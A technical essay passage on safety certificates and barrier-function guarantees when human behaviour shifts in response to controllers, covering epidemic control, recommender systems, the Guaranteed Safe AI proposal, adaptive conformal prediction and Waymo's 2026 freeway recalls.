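The fitted parameters are less certain than the smooth curves make them look. The SIR model gave β = 0.33 and γ = 0.2 per day, with a total population of 33 million, about a tenth of the real one. A larger model that included hospital patients and deaths, fitted after a correction for unreported cases, gave β = 0.53 and a population of 15 million, with people leaving the infected group at a rate of 0.18 per day. Early in the outbreak, when almost everyone is susceptible, holding infections steady requires cutting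 contacts by 39% in the first model and 66% in the second. If the second model is right and people cut their contacts by 39%, infections double about every five days.

The fit also uses what people did as the input, so the certificate shows which behaviour would keep infections below the limit, but not which order would produce it.

### Acting on old data

People develop symptoms days after infection and get tested days after that. Molnár and colleagues estimated the total delay at 11 days. In mid-March 2020, US infections grew from a few thousand to more than a hundred thousand in that time. In the worked example, infections without restrictions multiply by 6.5 in 11 days, so a controller that relies on reported infections acts far too late.

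The proposed remedy is a predictor that takes the latest measurement and runs the model forward to the present. If the prediction is exact, the original guarantee holds. The simulations used exact predictions, so they do not show how well the controller works when predictions are wrong.

A theorem in the paper does cover errors. Suppose they make the cut too small by at most δ. Infections then stay below

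I_max / (1 − δβS/k),

provided that δβS is less than k. The simulations set k to a tenth of the recovery rate, which in the worked example is 0.01 per day. An error of one percentage point then allows infections to reach 37% above the limit, and at 3.7 points the formula gives no bound at all. Raising k to 0.05 reduces the 37% to 6%, but restrictions then start later and tighten faster.

Hospital data are more accurate than case counts but arrive later. Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022), in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, compared the two signals and found that either the noise in case counts or the extra delay in hospital data can make the control unstable.

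### Orders that people only partly follow

A government chooses an order, and people decide how far to follow it. If they carry out a fraction c of the ordered cut, the government has to order 1/c times the cut it wants. The table shows the order needed to achieve the 63% cut.

| Share of the ordered cut that people carry out | Order needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 70% | 90% |
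| 63% | 100% |
| Below 63% | No order is enough |

If compliance is below 63%, no permitted order satisfies the barrier condition at the limit, so the barrier function is no longer a control barrier function for the real system.

The delay makes such a shortfall hard to notice. If the government orders a 63% cut and people carry out 70% of it, the real cut is 44%. Infections then grow by 5% a day while the predictor's forecast stays level. By the time the first day's infections appear in the data, the true number is 75% above the forecast.

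Compliance can also depend on how strict the order is, which is a response shift. Suppose it falls in a straight line from 100% for the mildest order to 60% for complete isolation. A government that orders a 25% cut sees 90% compliance and, assuming that rate will hold, calculates that it needs to order a 70% cut to hold infections at the limit. But compliance with that order is only 72%, so the real cut is 50% and infections double about every 20 days. Even an order for complete isolation produces a real cut of only 60%, so no order can hold infections at the limit under this response.

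Several recent models add compliance to the state. In *Optimal Control of an SIR Model with Noncompliance as a Social Contagion* (2025), refusal to comply spreads from person to person like the disease, and the government has separate inputs for slowing infection and for restoring compliance through education. *A Compartmental Model for Epidemiology with Human Behavior and Stochastic Effects* (2025) cites conflicting evidence on whether people who stop complying start again. Some research suggests that fatigue makes this unlikely, while other work finds that well-run public campaigns raise compliance. If people do not start complying again, a strict order in March may use up compliance that the government needs in October, so the certificate has to guarantee that compliance stays above 63% and that infections stay below the limit.

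Average compliance also doesn't show who complies. *Changes in behaviour when adherers to an intervention experience a different epidemic* (2026) models people who follow the measures and people who do not as separate groups, each with its own infection rate. Suppose that in the worked example 30% of people ignore the order and mostly meet one another. Average compliance is then 70%, but infections among the 30% grow at 17% a day however strictly everyone else isolates.

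People also protect themselves without an order. In *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025), the infection rate falls as the number of infected people rises. If fear alone lowers β by 30% in the worked example, the order needs to achieve only a 47% cut. But fear fades when the policy works, so a government that measured fear's effect at the peak will order too small a cut afterwards. *Optimal Control of Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) proves that under fairly general conditions the optimal policy is "filling the box", or not intervening until infections reach the limit and then holding them there. This keeps the system on the edge of the certified set, where any shortfall in compliance immediately pushes infections over the limit.

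### Connected populations

People travel, so one city's infections depend on its neighbours' policies. Samadi, Butler and Paré (2026), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics*, give each population i its own limit x̄_i on the infected fraction x_i and its own input u_i. The input raises the recovery rate, for example through treatment or rapid isolation of cases, instead of cutting contacts. If every neighbour is at its own limit and nobody has recovered yet, population i can hold its limit only if its maximum effort is at least

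(1 − x̄_i)(β_ii + Σ_j β_ij x̄_j/x̄_i) − γ_i,

where the sum runs over its neighbours and β_ij is the rate at which infections in population j cause infections in i. A neighbour with a lax limit therefore raises the effort that population i needs.

The robust version adds a margin for errors, as in the tightened barrier condition for vehicles. One choice of margin is constant, and the other grows as infections fall, because a count of ten cases has a much larger relative error than a count of ten thousand. In a simulation of three populations, both margins kept infections below the limits. The smallest gap between infections and the limits averaged 2.3 percentage points with the growing margin and 1.6 with the constant one, but the growing margin required 47% more total effort.

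The simulation is weaker evidence than the theorem. The formula above requires a maximum effort of 0.57 for the third population, but only 0.41 was available. The population stayed below its limit because the worst case did not occur. The simulated noise was also normally distributed, so it had no upper bound, but the proof assumes one. The limits allowed 35% to 45% of people to be infected at once. The study used no real data and left reporting delays to future work.

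The proof also assumes that the neighbours keep to their own limits. *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems* (2024) relaxes this assumption by calculating how much non-compliance an agent can tolerate from its neighbours before it can no longer keep itself safe, given their current states and the dynamics of the network. A health authority that trusted the model could use this number to decide when to stop relying on a neighbour's promise.

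### Recommender systems with users who react

On an online platform, the state can be users' opinions and the input can be the platform's recommendations. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, modelled each user's next opinion as a weighted average of the user's initial opinion, the opinions of others and the recommendation. They calculated the lowest and highest opinions that any steady recommendation could produce in the long run. If an acceptable range contains both extremes, no steady recommendation can push opinions out of it permanently. But in their model, each recommendation influences users whether or not they engage with it.

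Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, let a user refuse. Opinions range from −1 to 1. Let x₀ be the user's original opinion, x̄ the weighted average opinion of the people who influence the user, and r the recommendation. The user's next opinion is

ax₀ + bx̄ + (1 − a − b)r after a click, and (ax₀ + bx̄)/(a + b) otherwise.

A reactive user clicks at random with some probability, which falls by a fixed factor whenever the user's opinion has moved at least δ from x₀.

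The main theorem applies to a user whose opinion would eventually move more than δ from the original if they clicked constantly. With probability one, this user's probability of clicking falls to zero. This happens because, at any fixed positive probability, a long run of clicks eventually moves the opinion past δ, and the user then lowers the probability again.

For example, take a = 0.4, b = 0.3, an original opinion of 0 for everyone and a constant recommendation of 1. Users who always click reach an opinion of 0.43. A reactive user with δ = 0.2 eventually stops clicking but is still influenced by friends whose opinion is 0.43, and settles at 0.18. Without friends, the user would return to 0.

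The departure depends heavily on the assumed rule, which lets the probability fall but never rise. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) describes an earlier model with a single user, who clicks on a fixed schedule and cuts back only until the drift is within tolerance, and so can keep using the platform. The later theorem also assumes that everyone else clicks on everything, that the reactive user influences nobody, and that the platform repeats one recommendation forever. Both studies tested their results in simulation, not on real users.

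For a certificate that limits how far opinions drift, a model with passive users is the cautious choice in these examples, because reactive users drift less. The same model is incautious when safety depends on people seeing something. A platform that relies on a health warning to correct a rumour cannot reach users who have stopped clicking. Its logs will also contain less and less data on these users, since most of the remaining clicks come from people who do not react.

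### Public trust in AI

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models how public trust in government uses of AI and controversy about them affect each other. Each person's trust depends on their own initial trust, the controversy they perceive and other people's trust. Controversy comes from a constant background rate plus a memory of past controversy and trust. A share m of that memory survives each time step, and e is the extra controversy that existing controversy generates.

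The model is linear, so a single matrix J describes how a disturbance to trust and controversy changes from one step to the next. Every disturbance eventually dies out exactly when the spectral radius of J, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is less than 1. In the simulations, this was almost the same as

m + e < 1.

With m = 0.5, the system became unstable when e rose above about 0.50. The sum also determines how fast the system recovers. When the sum is 0.9, a disturbance halves in about seven steps, and when it is 0.99, halving takes 69 steps.

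Lai and colleagues conclude that a society can be fragile with high trust or stable with low trust. This follows because their model is linear, so the level of trust does not appear in J. For the same reason, a scandal of any size leaves the system's stability unchanged. Real trust might behave differently, for instance if people stop believing corrections once trust falls below some level. The researchers note that their model lacks such tipping effects. They did not fit the parameters to data, and they simulated groups of five or ten people.

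Even with the right parameters, stability would be a weaker guarantee than a barrier function provides. A disturbance can grow before it dies out, so trust could fall below a critical level before recovering. Lai and colleagues also warn that recovery is not the same as fairness, since public anger may fade without anyone correcting the harm that caused it.

### Institutions change the equations

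Drivers, patients and users act within the dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u). A legislature, court or regulator can change f, the permitted inputs and the definition of failure. An action bound does not cover these changes, because it limits what people do under fixed rules.

In the epidemic example, suppose a court rules that no order may cut contacts by more than half. The ruling doesn't change the virus or the public, but it forbids the 63% cut needed to stop infections from growing at S = 0.9. Infections then grow until S falls to 0.67, and they peak at 3.3% of the population even if almost nobody is infected at the start and the government uses its full powers throughout. If hospitals can cope with 1%, the ruling has made every state with S = 0.9 and any infections unsafe.

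Changing the objective has a similar effect. If a health ministry lowers the infection limit from 1% to 0.5% because nurses have left, a population with 0.8% infected is immediately outside the new safe set, although the epidemic has not changed.

A designer can prepare for such changes by listing the rules an institution might adopt and certifying each separately. A switch is safe if the current state lies in the certified set for the new rules. If institutions can change rules without notice, the controller has to keep the system in states that belong to every certified set. If they give notice, the controller only needs to be able to bring the system into the new set before the change takes effect. In the example, the government would have had to keep restrictions on until far more people were immune, or until a vaccine arrived. The list also has to be complete, and institutions sometimes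 adopt rules nobody expected.

Institutions may also change the rules because of how the controller performs. A successful epidemic policy can lead voters to think it was unnecessary. The models above leave this out. Molnár and colleagues allow any cut between 0 and 1 throughout, and Lai and colleagues leave institutional response to future versions.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. A developer would supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it does not. A verified barrier function fits this description, with the assumed dynamics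 as the world model and the safe set as the specification.

The world model should cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification, and preferably overestimate the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which is no world model at all, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully checked are level 3. One system can combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its users.

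They acknowledge that people are hard to model, since a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and interpretable would itself amount to a generally intelligent AI. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check all of them, which is in effect an action bound.

The world model may also be wrong. If it fails with probability at most ε in each of n steps, the chance that the proven property holds in reality is at least (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping the bound at 99% over the same number of steps requires an ε of about 0.00001, and rates that small are hard to establish for human behaviour because of the sample-size limits described earlier.

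### Can anyone model people well enough?

The main objection to the proposal comes from an earlier paper, Jilk's *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016), which showed that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI program always follows a given set of rules. A developer can avoid this problem by checking each action before the AI carries it out, as a safety filter does. But rules about actions are useful only if they prevent bad consequences, and predicting consequences for people requires psychological and sociological models, which Jilk calls "far less successful than models of physics". He concludes that researchers should stop speaking of certainty about general AI.

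Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2025 post that names the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive. In the comments, one reader asked how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology". To be useful, this would have to be a bound on people's actions that includes everything they might do and still leaves the AI some helpful action that is safe. Another comment dismissed the idea that anyone could do this as "risible".

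Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is true and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be wrong, and some safeguards, such as a lower speed near a school, need far fewer of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans would show that accurate models of the world are possible. But a planner needs to predict people's reactions to one plan, while a verifier has to cover every reaction to every action the AI might take. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret, and they want a model that people can audit.

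A third reply is to use a set of models and require safety in all of them. For the two COVID-19 fits, this means cutting contacts by 66%, when 39% would be enough if the first fit were right. With 80% compliance, the order would have to call for an 83% cut. Neither model includes people's reaction to the order, so the set may still not contain an accurate model, and adding models that do include it could leave no order that is safe in all of them.

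Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, suggests aiming for guarantees that hold with high probability instead of absolute ones. He argues that control theory should cover AI systems from the hardware up to regulation, and that stochastic control, which models noise and uncertainty explicitly, answers the complaint that formal methods are infeasible. Stochastic control does relax what the verifier has to prove, but someone still has to supply the probabilities, and probabilities of human behavior can change when the controller changes. His detailed example covers a model's training and outputs, where noise follows a known distribution, but not the social layers at the top.

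The most convincing reply is to narrow the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a computer that provably rejects logins without the right credentials. Neither proof needs a model of human psychology, because each property concerns how the machine behaves whatever people ask of it. One commenter doubted most of the programme but thought AI could help with software security in this way.

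The synthesiser's proof shows only that this machine will not make the listed pathogens. A customer may still order harmless-looking fragments and join them elsewhere, or buy from a supplier without the safeguard. Whether the pathogen gets made then depends on what customers, suppliers and regulators do, which the proof does not cover.

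## Monitoring the assumptions after deployment

A certificate can stop applying after deployment, even if the software has not changed, because people start to behave differently or the machine meets conditions that its designers left out. The operator therefore has to keep checking the assumptions for as long as the machine runs. The machine can widen its bound on a person's actions during an encounter if the person does something unexpected. The operator can also discover over many encounters that a bound is wrong and withdraw the certificate.

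### Widening the bound when the model fits badly

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated car that adjusts its action bound while it drives. The model assumes that a human driver prefers manoeuvres with a high reward R, which counts progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. The driver either leads and expects the car to adapt, or follows and adapts to the car. The probability of a manoeuvre is proportional to e^(βR), where β measures how closely the driver keeps to the model. A driver with a high β almost always picks the manoeuvre with the highest R. When β is near zero, the model is almost no help in predicting what the driver will do, because all manoeuvres are about equally likely.

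The car repeats these steps:

1. Hold a belief, which is a probability for each combination of role (leader or follower) and β (0.1, 1 or 20).
2. Observe what the driver does. Multiply each probability by how likely that combination made the observed behaviour, then rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Average the predictions over the belief, and discard manoeuvres with a probability of 0.001 or less.
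4. Use the extreme accelerations and turning rates among the remaining manoeuvres as the action bound, and look up the unsafe states for that bound in a set computed in advance.

As a simplified example, suppose a driver can either yield or not, the reward for yielding is 1 higher than for not yielding, and the three values of β start out equally likely. The probability of not yielding is about 27% if β is 1 and 48% if β is 0.1, but only about 2 in a billion if β is 20. The driver has to yield 18 times before the average probability of not yielding drops below 0.001 and the bound excludes that action. One failure to yield then raises the probability to 27%, and the bound includes the action again.

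In simulated roundabouts, the car never collided in 20 encounters with each type of driver. With drivers who followed the model, the safety controller took over 4.7% of the time, compared with 23.3% when it guarded against every physically possible action. With a distracted driver who ignored the car, the two rates were almost the same (41.7% and 42.1%) because the bound had widened to include nearly all of those actions.

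Tian and colleagues then removed β, so that the car inferred only the driver's role and otherwise relied completely on the model. With the distracted driver, the safety controller took over only 11.3% of the time, and the car collided in 25% of encounters. The estimated bound no longer contained the driver's actions.

Zero collisions in 20 encounters is compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Widening the bound enlarges the set of unsafe states, and the car may already be inside the larger set.

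### How long the evidence takes

In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate how quickly a robot can learn that its model of a person is wrong. They treat the learning algorithm as a dynamical system. Its state combines the person's position with the robot's belief, and its input is the person's behaviour. Reachability analysis then gives the shortest learning time, which occurs when the person's behaviour is as informative as possible, and the longest, which occurs when it is as misleading as the designer allows.

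In one example, a robot in a bookshop models a pedestrian as walking to the door, and observes the pedestrian every 0.45 seconds. Starting from even odds, it needs two to six observations, or 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, to become 90% confident that the model does not fit. These times are lower limits, because real pedestrians are not trying to be informative. Detection is fastest in the open space near the door, where the pedestrian can walk away from it, and slower in a cramped corner, where every available move could be the start of a route to the door. It also takes longer if the robot starts out confident in its model.

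The longest learning time matters when a robot plans to drop a precaution. In another simulation, an automated car turned left while an oncoming driver might go straight or also turn. The car guarded against both possibilities at first and later only against the likelier one. When it switched after 0.33 seconds, starting from even odds, the smallest distance between the cars averaged −0.76 m, meaning they overlapped. When it waited for the longest learning time, the average was 0.55 m, and the car ended up closer to its goal than one that guarded against both possibilities throughout. However, the calculation of the longest learning time excluded actions that the model rated as unlikely for the driver's true goal, so the car could take longer to identify the goal of a driver who behaves unusually.

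### Detecting harder braking

In the earlier example, the designer assumed the human would brake at 6 m/s² at most, but the human braked at 8 m/s². The cars started 5 m apart, both at 20 m/s. Although the automated car braked fully throughout, the gap shrank to 5 − t² metres after t seconds.

Suppose the automated car measures the human's braking ten times a second, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 m/s². Its model allows two braking rates, 6 and 8 m/s². By Bayes' rule, a measurement z adds (z − 7)/2 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 8. The measurements average 8, so each adds 0.5 on average. The car revises its bound once the probability of 8 reaches 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

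| Initial probability of 8 m/s² | Measurements needed | Time | Gap lost | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 s | 0.3 m | 4.7 m |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 s | 0.8 m | 4.2 m |
| 1% | 14 | 1.4 s | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.1% | 19 | 1.9 s | 3.6 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.01% | 23 | 2.3 s | 5.0 m | None: the cars collide after 2.2 s |

These are typical numbers, and noise makes individual cases faster or slower. Even with the fastest detection, the car cannot avoid the collision by braking, because it is already braking as hard as it can. Under the revised bound of 8 m/s², h was −8.3 m from the start, and full braking only keeps it there. The car would have to avoid the collision some other way, such as by steering into a free lane.

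A car further back has more time to wait for evidence, but if it holds its speed during the 14 measurements, h under the revised bound falls by 28 m. Assuming 8 m/s² from the beginning requires only 8.3 m of extra gap.

Detection is therefore more useful for protecting later encounters than the current one. Most drivers who brake harder than the bound will do so when the car behind has room to spare, so a fleet can record many violations before one causes a crash. Suppose the operator claims that at most one hard-braking event in 10,000 exceeds the bound, and the fleet records 20,000 such events a week. If the claim is true, the fleet should average no more than about two violations a week, and seven or more would occur by chance in less than 0.5% of weeks. Seven violations in a week is therefore a reasonable trigger for withdrawing the certificate, although the chance of a false alarm over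 a year of weekly checks could still reach about 21%.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

Standard conformal prediction calculates an error bound once, from past data. *CoCoNav* (2026), which describes a method for robots moving through crowds, notes that this approach is not designed to track errors that change over time. Adaptive conformal methods update the bound C after every prediction. The simplest rule is

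next C = C + η(miss − δ),

where miss is 1 if the last error exceeded C and 0 otherwise, δ is the acceptable share of misses and η sets the size of the adjustment. Adding up the changes over T predictions gives

share of misses − δ = (final C − first C)/(ηT).

If the errors have an upper limit, C stays within a fixed range. The right-hand side then shrinks to zero as T grows, so the share of misses approaches δ. This argument does not require exchangeability, so it holds even when people react to the controller.

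But it doesn't limit when the misses occur. Suppose δ = 5%, η = 0.2 m/s², the current bound on the error in predicted braking is 1 m/s², and the system makes ten predictions a second. A driver then brakes 6 m/s² harder than predicted. Each miss raises the bound by 0.19 m/s², so the bound takes 27 misses, or 2.7 seconds, to cover the error. In the braking example, the cars collided after 2.2 seconds. If the bound covers the errors in the next 513 predictions, 27 of the 540 predictions are misses, which is exactly the 5% target, even though every miss happened during the emergency.

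With η = 2 m/s², the bound catches up after three misses, but it then falls by 1 m/s² for every second without a miss. For any η, the rule keeps lowering the bound until misses occur again. An operator can avoid this by letting the rule raise the safety margin but never lower it below the value used in verification. The share of misses may then stay below δ, which does not reduce safety.

Tests in crowds show the same weakness. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage can temporarily fall below its 90% target in unfamiliar situations because the prediction errors change substantially. Its navigation software also trims the predicted regions, which alone removes the nominal coverage guarantee.

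### Waymo's freeway suspension

In November 2026, Waymo took its robotaxis off US freeways after they had repeatedly entered closed lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six earlier events in Phoenix in April, in which robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. In May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

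Eight more robotaxis entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but three more robotaxis entered a coned-off freeway a few days later. The next day, a robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban will last until the company demonstrates an effective correction, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries.

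None of these reports says that Waymo uses neural certificates, but the case shows how conditions can leave the expected range while the quantities in a certificate look normal. A car in a closed lane can keep the correct distance from every vehicle ahead while nobody around it exceeds the action bound. A monitor that checks only gaps and braking would miss the problem, so it also has to look for cones, closure signs, workers on foot and police directing traffic.

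The case also shows why a fix needs its own evidence that it works. Waymo had eight events in 37 days, or about one every 4.6 days. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 139 days without an event, at the same daily freeway mileage, to be 95% confident that an update had cut the rate to a tenth or less. Tests on closed roads could provide evidence sooner if the staged closures resemble real ones. A separate NHTSA investigation concerns robotaxis that passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

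### Withdrawing and renewing a certificate

For every encounter, the car should log the state, the value of h, the predicted and actual human actions, the filter's interventions, the road and weather conditions and the software version. The operator has to keep the logs of uneventful encounters too, because calculating a violation rate requires the total number of encounters.

The operator should decide in advance which events void the certificate and what happens next:

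| Event | What the car does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| One person exceeds the action bound | Switches to a wider bound for the rest of the encounter | Checks whether the measurement was right |
| Violations exceed the claimed rate | Uses the wider bound everywhere | Withdraws the certificate for the affected roads |
| The car meets an excluded condition, such as a lane closure | Slows down, starts the fallback policy and requests help | Keeps other cars away |
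| The software, sensors or brakes change | Drives only under supervision | Verifies and calibrates again |

The fallback policy must not rely on the assumption that has just failed. Stopping in the lane, for example, protects workers ahead but depends on the drivers behind noticing in time. The car should also treat an excluded condition as continuing until it has evidence otherwise. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

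A withdrawal can be partial. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo kept driving on city streets and continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

To renew the certificate, the operator first calculates a new bound from recent data. If the certificate covers that bound, recalibration is enough. Otherwise, engineers have to verify the certificate again for the new bound, and retrain it if verification fails. They can save time by verifying certificates for several bounds in advance, such as 6, 8 and 10 m/s². The car then drives under supervision, because the new controller may change how people behave. It returns to full service one area at a time.

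### What a certificate should claim

A written claim lets someone else check whether the guarantee still applies. Here is a model statement for the car-following example, with invented data:

> Controller version 4 keeps the car at least 5 m behind the vehicle ahead on dry, divided highways in daylight, at speeds up to 30 m/s. Engineers have verified this for every state in the certified set. This assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and that no vehicle cuts in. It also assumes that the car reacts within half a second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time and can brake at 6 m/s², and that its measurement errors stay within the stated limits. Between 1 March and 31 August 2026, with version 4 installed, the fleet recorded 30,000 independent hard-braking events by vehicles ahead, and none exceeded 8 m/s². With 95% confidence, at most one such event in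 10,000 exceeds that bound, for drivers and roads like those recorded. This claim expires on 28 February 2027, or earlier if the software, sensors or brakes change, or if seven violations occur within 20,000 events. It does not apply at lane closures or where police direct traffic.

The probability in this claim is the rate at which drivers exceed the bound. It differs from the collision rate, which also depends on the gap and on events the claim excludes, such as another vehicle cutting in.

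A new controller has no such record when it is first deployed. If a car encounters one hard-braking event every 100 km, collecting 30,000 events takes 3 million km of driving, or 100 days for 100 cars that each drive 300 km a day. Until then, the operator needs trained supervisors in the cars or a bound wide enough not to depend on the missing data.
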